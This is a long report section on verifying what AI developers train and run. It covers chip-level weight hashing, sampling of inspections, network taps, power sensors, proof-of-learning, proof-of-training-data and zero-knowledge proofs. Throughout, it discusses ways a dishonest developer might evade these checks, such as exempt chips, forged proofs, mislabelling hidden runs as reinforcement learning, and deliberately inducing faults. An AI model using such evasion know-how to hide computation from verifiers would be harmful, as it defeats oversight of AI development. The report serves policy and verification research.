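The second step is the hardest. A developer could disguise the weights of a new model as some other kind of output, or connect chips that run the logging software to chips that don't. To guard against such connections, each chip could require a certificate from the other before they work together. A limited version of the job certificates already exists as open-source software, but Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised code and data as an unsolved problem.

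### Fingerprints of the weights

A less ambitious design, by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, records only the weights in a chip's memory at a few random moments. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the developer spreads its weights over many. Each chip's share changes with every training step, and the values at any given moment are almost certain to be unique to that run. The scheme works like this:

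1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its lowest layer of system software) pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. Shavit assumes one copy every ten days on average.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. It stores the hash in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer keeps the copy itself.
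3. For every training run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
4. The verifier picks chips at random from her own list. An inspector visits them, or the developer sends them to a neutral site.
5. The inspector checks each chip's serial number, reads its hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
6. For each hash, the developer must produce the transcript of the run it came from, and the verifier tests by re-execution whether that run would have produced those weights.

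The copies have to be made at random times because the developer could otherwise load harmless weights just before each one. At this rate, 20,000 chips training the research model for 87 days would save about 174,000 hashes. The developer would have to attribute every hash an inspector found to a declared run, and a false attribution should fail the test in step 6.

Shavit designed the scheme for rules that apply only to training runs above a compute threshold. A hash from early in a run can't prove a violation of such a rule, since the developer might have stopped soon afterwards, so he guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the threshold. If developers had to register every run before starting it, a hash from the first day of a run would be enough to show that the developer had left it off the register.

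A more serious gap in the scheme is that the firmware has no simple way to tell whether a job is training a neural network. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and different programs keep their weights in different parts of memory. Shavit accepts that some chips must be exempt until someone finds a way to recognise training, so his guarantee covers only the chips that a developer allows the verifier to monitor. A developer with an undeclared model to train would use the exempt ones. Shavit suggests pressing developers to enrol a growing share of their chips.

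### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a share *f* of the developer's chips worked on an undeclared run, and the verifier inspects *q* chips at random. The chance that any one pick misses the run is 1 − *f*. The chance that all *q* picks miss it is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *q* times, or (1 − *f*)^*q*. So the chance of including at least one chip from the run is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*q*.

With *f* = 5 per cent and *q* = 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. The formula assumes that each pick is independent, so the verifier's chances are very slightly better if she never picks the same chip twice.

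The size of the fleet isn't in the formula, but it determines *f*. The 20,000 chips for the research model are 20 per cent of a fleet of 100,000, so 14 inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. In a fleet of 1 million they are 2 per cent, and the verifier needs about 150 inspections, as she did when looking for missing chips. If she had to sample from all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count of the world's stock, she would need about 3,000, which is still manageable.

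Small runs are much harder to find. According to Shavit, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a complete training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP in a fleet of 100,000 H100s, the verifier would have to inspect about 60 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the verifier would have to inspect more than 24,000. If an engineer fine-tunes a model on eight of the fleet's chips over a weekend, 60 inspections have about a one in 200 chance of including one of the eight.

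Including a chip in the sample isn't the same as detecting the run. Several other things have to go right:

- The verifier's list must include the chips that did the work, and the developer must not be able to influence or predict her choice.
- The chip must have saved a record during the run. At one copy every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in thirty days.
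- The record must still be there, or its absence must be visible to the inspector.
- The verifier must be able to tell that the record doesn't belong to any declared run.
- She must be confident enough in the result to act on it.

If an included chip leads to detection with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*q*. The 60 inspections still catch the run about 95 per cent of the time if *d* is 95 per cent, but the rate falls to 78 per cent if *d* is 50 per cent and to 26 per cent if *d* is 10 per cent.

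The verifier can make up for a low *d* by inspecting more chips only if the failures are independent. If the developer has found a flaw that lets it erase the logs on all its chips without a trace, *d* is zero, and she would find nothing even if she inspected every chip. The sampling rule therefore reduces the work of inspection but depends heavily on the security of the chips.

Several companies could also lend a few chips each to a shared run, so that *f* is tiny at each company. To address this, Shavit treats all the world's chips as one fleet. He estimated that catching 10^25 FLOP runs among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. About 20 million such chips would require twice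 as many inspectors, which still seems a small number for a treaty of this importance.

### Whether the chips' security is good enough

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips, or in the next generation, would withstand attacks by a determined developer. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. The experts Baker and colleagues interviewed generally wanted chips to have a separate, simple area reserved for security functions, but most AI chips lack one.

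The chip's owner also has unlimited time alone with it. Shavit agrees that a well-resourced owner can defeat a chip's protections, but says most such attacks cause physical damage that an inspector could find. He would let the chips send their logs remotely and use inspections to catch tampering. The inspections wouldn't catch attacks that use only software.

Chipmakers can't correct most hardware flaws after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A verifier who needed on-chip logs might have to wait until most of the world's chips had been replaced.

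Commercial demand is driving some improvement, since customers want to protect their own models and data. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the British chip designer Graphcore have released or announced forms of confidential computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing didn't yet cover jobs spread over several graphics chips, which ruled out large training runs. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would cover them. Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers.

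American rules on chip security have mostly concerned exports. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required strong security at some foreign data centres from 2026, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress the same month, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Neither measure would require chips to record which models they had trained, and the EU and state laws described earlier don't require such records either.

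### Taps on the network

Since chips in a training run constantly exchange data, the verifier can also monitor the cables between them. A network tap copies the data passing through a connection, usually without disturbing it. The chip can't alter this copy, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip's own log.

The closer a tap is to the chip, the more it records and the harder it is to install. Chips in the same server exchange terabytes of data a second over proprietary connections, and their memory comes in the same package as the processor. Baker and colleagues think taps inside a server would require changes to some of the industry's most advanced hardware. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and follow more open standards. Taps on these connections are easier to add to existing machines, but they miss everything that happens inside a server.

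Nobody could store all this data. Baker and colleagues calculate that the full traffic through one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about 0.1 to 10 seconds. Even at the slowest rate, that is 8,640 drives a day. The tap therefore has to keep a random sample, analyse the data as they pass, or reduce them to hashes. A random sample is enough to catch a long training run, because the run sends similar traffic for weeks and the developer can't know which moments the tap will keep.

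In their version, the tap saves samples of the data and of the small programs, called kernels, that tell a chip what to calculate. The verifier re-runs some of the kernels on a separate cluster that both sides guard, to confirm that they do what the developer claims. She then has to work out whether the samples fit only the declared job, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If the chips encrypt their messages, the samples are useless unless the developer makes the keys available inside the guarded cluster.

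Petrie and colleagues propose flexHEG, a design that seals the AI chip, its memory and a small monitoring device, the "guarantee processor", in one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor has access to all data and instructions going to and from the chip. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can combine their signed records into a single statement, for example that a model's training took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the actual number. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

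The devices could certify that no model above a given size had ever been trained on a particular set of chips. That is very close to what someone verifying that a disclosure is complete wants to know, but they would still need to establish that the developer had no other chips.

FlexHEG remains a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of it is feasible, but expect that early versions may need weaker security and simpler rules. The designs with the best access to the chip's traffic would need new hardware around the chip, so they would reach existing chips slowly, if at all.

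### MIRI's design for rival states

The tap itself is also a computer, and the United States and China would each suspect one that the other had built. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for MIRI, tries to avoid any chip that both sides have to trust. It follows a customer's request through the system:

1. The developer divides its servers into groups, perhaps of a few hundred chips, and everything that enters or leaves a group passes through a tap.
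2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Its circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it, and it doesn't interpret the traffic.
3. The developer keeps the traffic, along with a manifest of what each stretch of hashes represents.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching traffic to a sealed computing facility inside its own data centre.
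5. Three small clusters in that facility, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, separately reconstruct the request and re-run the computation.
6. If all three agree, the facility releases a very short verdict to both sides.

If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. To protect the developer, a splitter sends it a copy of everything that leaves the tap, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

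The design is better suited to inference than to training. A tap on a group's outside connection records the requests and answers but not the exchanges among the chips inside. To cover a large training run, the developer would have to treat the whole training cluster as one group, or the verifier would have to sample the much faster internal connections. If the whole cluster were one group, a developer could load the training data under a false description, train for months, and send little out until the end. The tap would hash the incoming data and perhaps the finished weights, but nothing in between.

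One partial remedy is a memory challenge. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it on a tight deadline. If the machine returns the correct data on time, it has no room left for another model. Cankaya estimates that the challenge would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its built-in drives. The challenge would interrupt a hidden run and force the developer to move the weights out past the tap, but the developer could resume from a checkpoint afterwards.

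Much of the basic equipment exists. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and about 100 American telecoms providers have probes for legal wiretaps. But Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at the necessary speed with such simple circuits. The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying whether optical splitters work reliably on the fastest AI connections, and has run early experiments on wiping memory. The complete system has not been built. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

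### False alarms

Cankaya argues that random sampling works well against a developer that wants to keep its cheating secret, because the verifier has to catch it only once. This is true only if a single failed match is convincing evidence of cheating, and he acknowledges that one could also come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit or a mistake in the checking software. The two sides would need an agreed procedure for finding the cause, most of which he leaves for later work.

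Readers who discussed the draft objected that this leaves a central problem unsolved. The system would use AI inspectors to judge what a model was being used for, and these would make mistakes. A developer could keep its violations rare enough that the alarms they triggered blended in with the false ones, while the verifier got used to explaining alarms away. The readers also argued that the inspectors' error rate limits what any later procedure can prove, so how to respond to an alarm isn't just a political question.

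Suppose the software screens a million jobs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. That is 100 false alarms a day, and if cheating adds two real ones, nobody will notice from the total. To find those two, investigators would have to look into all 102 flagged jobs every day, and each investigation might expose some of the developer's secrets.

I think the objection is very strong against attempts to police how models are used, but weaker when the verifier only wants to know whether a model is on the list. Checking whether weights match a registered hash takes no judgement, and Cankaya describes it as unambiguous. A large hidden run would also look different from random faults, because a verifier who inspected neighbouring chips or later records would keep finding weights that matched no entry.

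Attribution is still a problem. A developer could deliberately cause harmless faults until the verifier came to regard failed matches as normal. Testing the equipment in advance, on work that both sides know to be honest, would give the verifier a baseline error rate. It would also be sensible to agree on how many faults would entitle her to a more intrusive inspection.

### Power meters and other sensors

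Sensors outside the chips are the easiest instruments to add to an existing data centre. An electricity meter on each server's power supply shows when the server was working and roughly how hard. Other sensors can record heat or electromagnetic signals. The verifier would use them like this:

1. Both sides inspect the sensors and install them with seals or cameras that would reveal tampering.
2. The sensors record readings for each server throughout the period.
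3. The verifier compares the readings with the declared jobs and looks for chips that were busy when the developer said they were idle, or whose pattern of power use doesn't fit the job.
4. She asks for an explanation of any mismatch and checks it by other means.

The research model's 20,000 chips would draw about 20 megawatts for 87 days. Meter readings would immediately show that the chips were in use if the developer had declared them idle. But if the developer had declared them busy with customer inference, the readings would show only that they were busy, and the verifier would have to rely on finer-grained patterns in power use to tell training from inference.

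Training and inference often produce different power patterns, but a developer may be able to change them. Baker and colleagues regard classifying workloads by these patterns as a useful supplement, but too coarse to be conclusive. They also worry that a developer could compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its expected power pattern, leaving time for undeclared work. Power readings don't identify which model was running. They can contribute to an estimate of the total FLOP, but the conversion is complicated enough to need a separate discussion.

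Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li had an AI inspector read data on power, temperature, memory, clock speed and utilisation. The inspector classified jobs as training or inference and estimated the size of the model. Readings such as utilisation normally come from the chip itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how well outside meters alone would work against a developer trying to fool them.

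Precise monitoring could require millions of sensors, one for each chip. Using one sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate, and a small hidden job would be harder to detect in the readings for the whole rack.

### Secrecy and power

All of these instruments collect information that developers want to protect. Weight fingerprints require the developer to keep copies of its weights, and network samples may contain training data or customers' private messages. Baker and colleagues warn that a tap or sensor could also contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

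The proposed safeguards mostly aim to keep the raw data inside the developer's building. The verifier gets hashes, and only an agreed result leaves the analysis facility. Both sides can publish the designs of the devices, take random samples apart, and physically limit how much data each device can send. These measures would help, but the analysis facility has to meet a very high standard. Cankaya points out that the verifier's own programmable machines would process weights and customer data there, so even a leak of a few bits could matter.

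In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn more broadly that governments could use such mechanisms to conduct surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. They call for rules on who may see the information and how they may use it. Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, would exempt personal computers, which seems to me the most important protection for ordinary people.

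Some designs would give the verifier control as well as information. A chip could stop working or slow down unless it regularly received a new licence, and whoever issued the licences could shut down a company's or a country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues would let the parties decide who sets the rules for a flexHEG device, from the owner alone to a group of states acting together. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In another version, a few of the developer's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifier could see every licence but not block any.

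A verifier who only wants to check a developer's list of models and training runs needs records that the developer can't secretly change. She doesn't need the power to disable chips, and leaving it out would remove one of the strongest reasons for a state to refuse the logging instruments. But a verifier who can update the logging software could add new functions later, so the developer would want a say in every update. The verifier would then have to make sure that the developer couldn't use that say to block fixes for known flaws.

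## Testing whether declared training and inference really took place

A developer can hide an undeclared training run by attributing its computing to inference that never took place. It can also overstate the length of a real training run. If it declares a ninety-day run but finishes in sixty, it can use the other thirty days of computing for an undeclared run, because the declaration already accounts for that time.

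To find out whether anything is missing from the list, the verifier therefore has to test the entries on it. The obvious test is re-execution, which means running the declared workload again and comparing the results. To re-run everything, a government would need as much computing for its audits as all AI developers combined (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*). Practical methods therefore re-run a small sample of the work or look for evidence of it that takes less computing to check.

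### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) presents the best-known method for checking that declared training took place. The method was designed partly for disputes over who owns a model. The company that trained the model has a record of how the weights developed, which a thief with only the final weights would have to invent.

The method works because each training step depends only on the current weights, the next batch of data and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. Anyone who has these can repeat a step from the middle of a run without repeating the earlier ones. During training, the developer logs:

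- the weights, once every *k* steps
- which items of data went into each step
- a hash of those items, so that it can't substitute others later
- the settings.

The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and can have it timestamped. The verifier checks it as follows:

1. She checks where the starting weights came from. If the developer says they were random, she applies a statistical test. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own.
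2. She measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), she picks the *Q* segments in which the weights moved furthest. Honest training usually moves them in small steps, so a shortcut is most likely to show up there.
4. She obtains the data for those segments and compares them with the logged hashes.
5. She loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment, repeats the *k* steps, and compares her weights with the next checkpoint in the log.
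6. She accepts the segment if the distance between the two sets of weights is no more than a tolerance, δ.

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the test in step 1 distinguished the weights of a small image network from random ones after an average of seven training steps, and those of a larger network after one. A developer would therefore have trouble passing off a partly trained model as a randomly initialized one, at least without tailoring the weights to the test.

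If an epoch has *S* steps, re-running the chosen segments takes about *Qk*/*S* as much computing as the original training. With 390 steps in an epoch, a checkpoint every 39 steps and one segment from each epoch, the fraction is a tenth. The verifier may still see nearly all the data. Over 200 epochs, the chance that a given item appears in at least one of her segments is 1 − 0.9^200, which is almost 1. In a run that uses each item only once, she would see about a tenth of the data.

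### Why re-execution needs a tolerance

Two chips can get different results from the same calculation because they round numbers and may add them in a different order. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

AI chips round their results and split each sum among thousands of parallel threads, so the order in which they combine the parts can change the total slightly. That order depends on the chip's design and on small delays in its memory, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024). Each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the differences build up.

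Jia and colleagues measured this build-up on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated a single step of the smaller network's training, the error was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, the error was 0.955, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced this error to 0.569, but they slowed training and made the model less accurate.

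The verifier has to re-run short segments and set the tolerance δ above the normal hardware error but well below 1. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* that later researchers produced false proofs that passed such checks, and found that formal security depends on open problems in learning theory.

Researchers disagree about how much a tolerance for hardware error helps a dishonest developer. Several papers claimed that a developer could misstate its training data and blame the small mismatch on the hardware. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured ordinary hardware error for several kinds of network, trained on tables, images and text. The mismatches from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who bases the tolerance on measured hardware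 error should catch these forgeries, although someone may still invent a better one.

Other researchers would allow no tolerance, arguing that the same hardware and software can reproduce a calculation exactly. Suliman and colleagues think this may suit some high-stakes cases but is unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original equipment. An international verifier would often lack it if the developer designs its own chips.

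### Getting an exact match

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical weights from different chips. The developer calculates with more digits than the model needs and regularly rounds the results. Most of the differences between chips are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. Sometimes a number lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip would round up and another down. In those cases the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

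This method reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia graphics chip, for an image network with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million. Because the match is exact, the two sides can compare short hashes instead of whole models. If the final hashes differ, they compare hashes from the middle of the run to see which half contains the first disagreement, then keep halving until they have narrowed it to one short interval. For a run with 18,000 saved points, this takes about 15 comparisons. A judge then needs to re-run only that interval to see who is right.

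In this scheme the auditor repeats the entire run, which is practical for an occasional dispute but not for routine checks. The technique would be more useful to a verifier who samples segments, because she could reject any difference at all.

If both sides use the same type of chip, the developer can instead make the software add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this adds 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to training time for a language model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. It is more difficult with larger models, because developers often split each layer among several chips. With current software, forcing a fixed order on the exchanges between those chips reduces the connection's speed by 64 to 89 per cent.

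### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues accept that some cheating will go unnoticed and try to make it unprofitable. Their scheme is for a blockchain network that pays strangers to train models. The system assigns random seeds, which determine every random choice in the run, and the trainer commits to the weights after each stage. Verifiers then re-run stages that the system picks at random, and the trainer loses its payment if they find a false one.

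In the experiments, each run trained a small image network in 1,000 stages, and each of five verifiers re-ran 50 of them. Checking an honest run took each verifier 171 seconds, or 6.1 per cent of the 2,782 seconds that training took. Together, the five used about 31 per cent as much time as the training. When each verifier checked at least ten stages, a cheating trainer lost money unless it had done at least 90 per cent of the work honestly.

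The scheme also tests the verifiers, who might get careless if almost every run is honest. In some stages, a fifth of them in the experiments, the trainer secretly uses an alternative batch of data. A verifier has to report which stages these are and can find out only by doing the work. A government could test its own inspectors the same way.

The financial argument may not apply to a developer with a secret model. Zhao and colleagues assume that a trainer cares about its payment and its computing costs, and they acknowledge that some trainers might have other reasons to cheat. An advanced model could be worth billions of dollars to the company that hides it, while the maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois is $3 million.

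### What a fake has to cost

Jia and colleagues wanted a proof to take at least as much computation to fake as to produce by honest training. This is close to the right standard for tracking chip use, because a developer that must use 10^25 FLOP to fake a 10^25 FLOP run frees no chips for other work.

The developer could also reuse a genuine proof. If it kept the full log of a run from before the rules began, it could declare that run as this year's work, and every segment would pass. To prevent this, the verifier could issue a fresh random number at the start of each declared run and require the developer to use it to choose the starting weights and data order. The starting weights and data order in an old log wouldn't match the new number.

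The developer might also do all the computing it declares but train a different model from the one it describes. To catch that, the verifier needs evidence of which data went into the run.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues propose a method for this, called proof-of-training-data. They want it to work even against a developer that spends more computing on deception than it spent on the original training. The developer first fixes the starting weights and the data order:

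1. It computes a hash H of each item in the dataset, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ.
2. It joins these hashes and a random number *r* of its own into one string, and hashes the string to get a seed: *s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*), where ∘ means joining.
3. It feeds *s* into public random-number generators, which produce the starting weights and the order of the data.
4. It trains in that order and saves checkpoints.
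5. It gives the verifier a transcript with the data, settings and checkpoints. She recomputes *s* and checks that the starting weights and the order follow from it.

Changing one bit of any item changes the seed and produces a completely different order, so a developer that claims a false dataset after training can't arrange the items to fit the checkpoints it already has. The number *r* lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same data.

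The verifier also needs to know whether the model really trained on the data in the transcript. Re-running segments is the most reliable check, but Choi and colleagues found a cheaper one to use first. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. They measure this memorisation as

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on item *d*,

where *W* is a checkpoint and loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. For an item that the developer says it used between checkpoints 7 and 8, M should jump at checkpoint 8. The verifier only has to run the checkpoints on a sample of the text, without training anything. With 1 per cent of the data, Choi and colleagues put the cost at 1.3 per cent of the original training.

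Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved every 1,000 steps. They also used public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models whose makers published the exact data order, in sizes from 70 million to 1 billion weights. Memorisation peaked at the expected checkpoint, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. When they inserted checkpoints that no training had produced, the pattern was missing.

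| What the simulated developer did | What the memorisation check showed | What else revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data | A clear difference from honest segments | Re-running the segment should confirm it |
| Added 50 per cent more web text to a segment | Nothing | The weights moved unusually far, and re-execution gave different weights |
| Added 5 per cent of computer code to a segment | Nothing | The same |

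The result on skipped data is probably the most useful for compute accounting. A developer that skips half of its declared data does only about half of the declared computing, and the verifier can notice the skipped data without re-running anything.

The memorisation check misses added data because the verifier can't test for text she has never seen. A developer that added a modest amount of data to a few segments could also escape detection by re-execution if the verifier happened to re-run other segments. The declared model would then differ from its description, perhaps dangerously, but the verifier would still have the model and could test it.

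Choi and colleagues describe their tests as a starting point. Memorisation seems weaker near the end of training, and the main experiments covered only language models. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat a segment of the run. If she doesn't have it, the developer could re-run the segment on its own chips, saving checkpoints more often. She would then test the shorter pieces, repeating the process until they were small enough for her machines.

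### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All these methods require the developer to show the verifier weights and data that it would prefer to keep secret. The verifier could work in a sealed facility, but with a chain of zero-knowledge proofs, one for each training step, she would not need to see the weights or data at all. The audit system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues uses such a chain.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference, because a run lasts much longer, involves randomness and has to carry its state from one step to the next. A proof of a single step must cover the model's predictions, the backward pass (which calculates how each weight should change) and the update to the weights.

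The largest language model in these experiments has 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a system called VeriLoRA proved one step of fine-tuning this model in about 250 seconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 29 days. The fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. For ordinary training, in which every weight can change, the proofs cover much smaller models.

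| System | What it proves | Number of weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step of an image network | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step of a language model | 13 billion, nearly all unchanged | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLM | One forward pass of a language model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds a step for a similar kind of fine-tuning, and a laptop could check the proof for the whole run in about 0.2 seconds. *zkDL* (2023) reduces the size of proofs by combining many training steps, so each extra step adds relatively little. Even with these advances, proving a frontier run is still too expensive. Baker and colleagues estimated that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a ninety-day run would take more than 120,000 years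 on the same chips.

*zkLLMPoT* avoids most of this overhead by proving only the finished model's score on questions that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. It does not prove the training itself, although its name refers to proof of training. The score is useful for checking claims about ability, but runs of 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP could produce the same one, so it does little to explain what the chips were doing.

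### A proposal for frontier runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that a practical proof of frontier training is possible. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029, and that it would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's training costs. They save most of the computation by proving small, randomly chosen parts of the run:

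1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the declared procedure.
3. During training, the chips hash several intermediate results in every layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the messages between servers.
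4. The auditor picks a step, an intermediate result and some random entries in it. The developer repeats that part of the calculation and supplies the numbers.
5. A proof shows that these numbers match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic is right, without revealing the numbers to the auditor.
6. The proofs also keep a running total of the FLOP used. If the run exceeds its declared maximum, the developer can't produce a valid proof for the next step.

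If 1 per cent of the entries in a result are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random picks miss all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. If only 0.01 per cent are wrong, the same number of picks has about a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The taps are needed because the developer produces all the other hashes itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues worry that without an independent record, it could invent consistent hashes for computation that never happened and use these false entries to hide another run. The taps help only if the auditor can match each message on the cable to the numbers in the calculation, which is still an open problem.

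Earlier systems convert a model's weights to whole numbers before proving anything, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The new design would check the chips' own arithmetic, including rounding, which is an advantage if the verifier wants to know what the hardware did.

The overhead estimate rests on little evidence so far. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead on eight chips and applied it to Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on 16,384 chips. They also list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has done. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kaizen, or with their own description of *zkDL* as working for tens of millions of weights. They may mean a proof of the chips' actual arithmetic, since Kaizen and *zkDL*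 used whole numbers.

The first version would cover only dense pre-training, which uses every weight to process every token. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, even though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that such models are becoming more important at the frontier. They also list reinforcement learning and training across several data centres as later extensions. A developer could therefore have a lot of legitimate work that the first version can't check, and could hide an undeclared run by falsely describing it as work of that kind.

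Even so, 36 months is shorter than the six to ten years that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take. The design would also keep the model's architecture secret, whereas the audit system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues requires the developer to reveal it.

### Reinforcement learning

The research model's 6 × 10^25 FLOP went into reinforcement learning. The attempts that the model learns from don't exist when the run begins, so the developer can't hash them or fix their order in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training. It can handle data that arrive in successive large batches, with a new seed for each batch, but in reinforcement learning the developer's model and scoring program help determine what the next batch contains.

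A verifier could still check parts of such a run. The developer would commit at the start to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds, and later to each batch of attempts before training on it. For a sample of batches, the verifier would then:

1. load the checkpoint that made the attempts
2. check that it produces the same attempts from the same tasks and seeds
3. run the scoring program on them
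4. repeat the change in the weights and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

The second step, generating the attempts, matters for counting compute because it can take much of the computing in a run. It may also be the hardest step to repeat. A model that is learning to program or browse the web acts on responses from other software, and those responses can change. Web pages are updated, and a program that once finished within its time limit may later exceed it. The developer would have to record every response, and the verifier would need a way to tell whether the records were genuine. Developers also often generate attempts with slightly older weights than the ones they are updating, so the log must identify the checkpoint that produced each attempt.

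These difficulties would give a dishonest developer a reason to describe a hidden run as reinforcement learning. If the verifier can repeat pre-training exactly but has to accept large unexplained differences when repeating reinforcement learning, a false description is less likely to be caught if it says the run was reinforcement learning.

### Checking inference

Inference is easier to check than training because the weights stay the same and each answer can be tested separately. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the developer logs the question, the answer, the model's hash and the random seed, the verifier can load the model and check whether it produces the same answer. This is faster than generating the answer was, because the verifier already has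 the whole answer and the model can process all of its tokens at once.

Rounding also complicates this test, because when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model draws. The verifier therefore has to allow a few mismatches, and the number she allows determines how often she accuses an honest developer and how often she misses a dishonest one.

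The rates of false accusations and missed substitutions depend on how much text the verifier checks. As an invented example, suppose an honest developer's hardware produces a mismatch in one token per 1,000, and a smaller model that a developer secretly used produces one in 20. The verifier checks 1,000 tokens and raises an alarm if she finds ten or more mismatches. If the mismatches are independent, she wrongly accuses an honest developer about once in 9 million checks and misses the smaller model less than once in 100 billion.

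A compressed copy of the declared model would be harder to catch. If it produced three mismatches per 1,000 tokens, the same check would almost always miss it. Checking 100,000 tokens would make the difference clear, because the verifier would expect about 300 mismatches instead of the declared model's 100. In practice, mismatches may come in clusters, so she would again need a baseline from honest work.

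A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from the declared model without revealing the weights. *zkLLMPoT* calculates about 127 bits of security for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, so the chance of accepting a false result is about 1 in 2^127. But in its tests, the proving time for a 13-billion-weight model was 131 seconds for 512 tokens on an Nvidia A100 chip. That figure adds up separate measurements of the main operations, so a complete system might take longer. At roughly two FLOP per weight for each token, the newer H100, running at 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed, could process the same tokens in about 0.03 seconds. Proving an answer would take thousands of times as much computing as producing it, so the verifier could ask for proofs of only a small sample.

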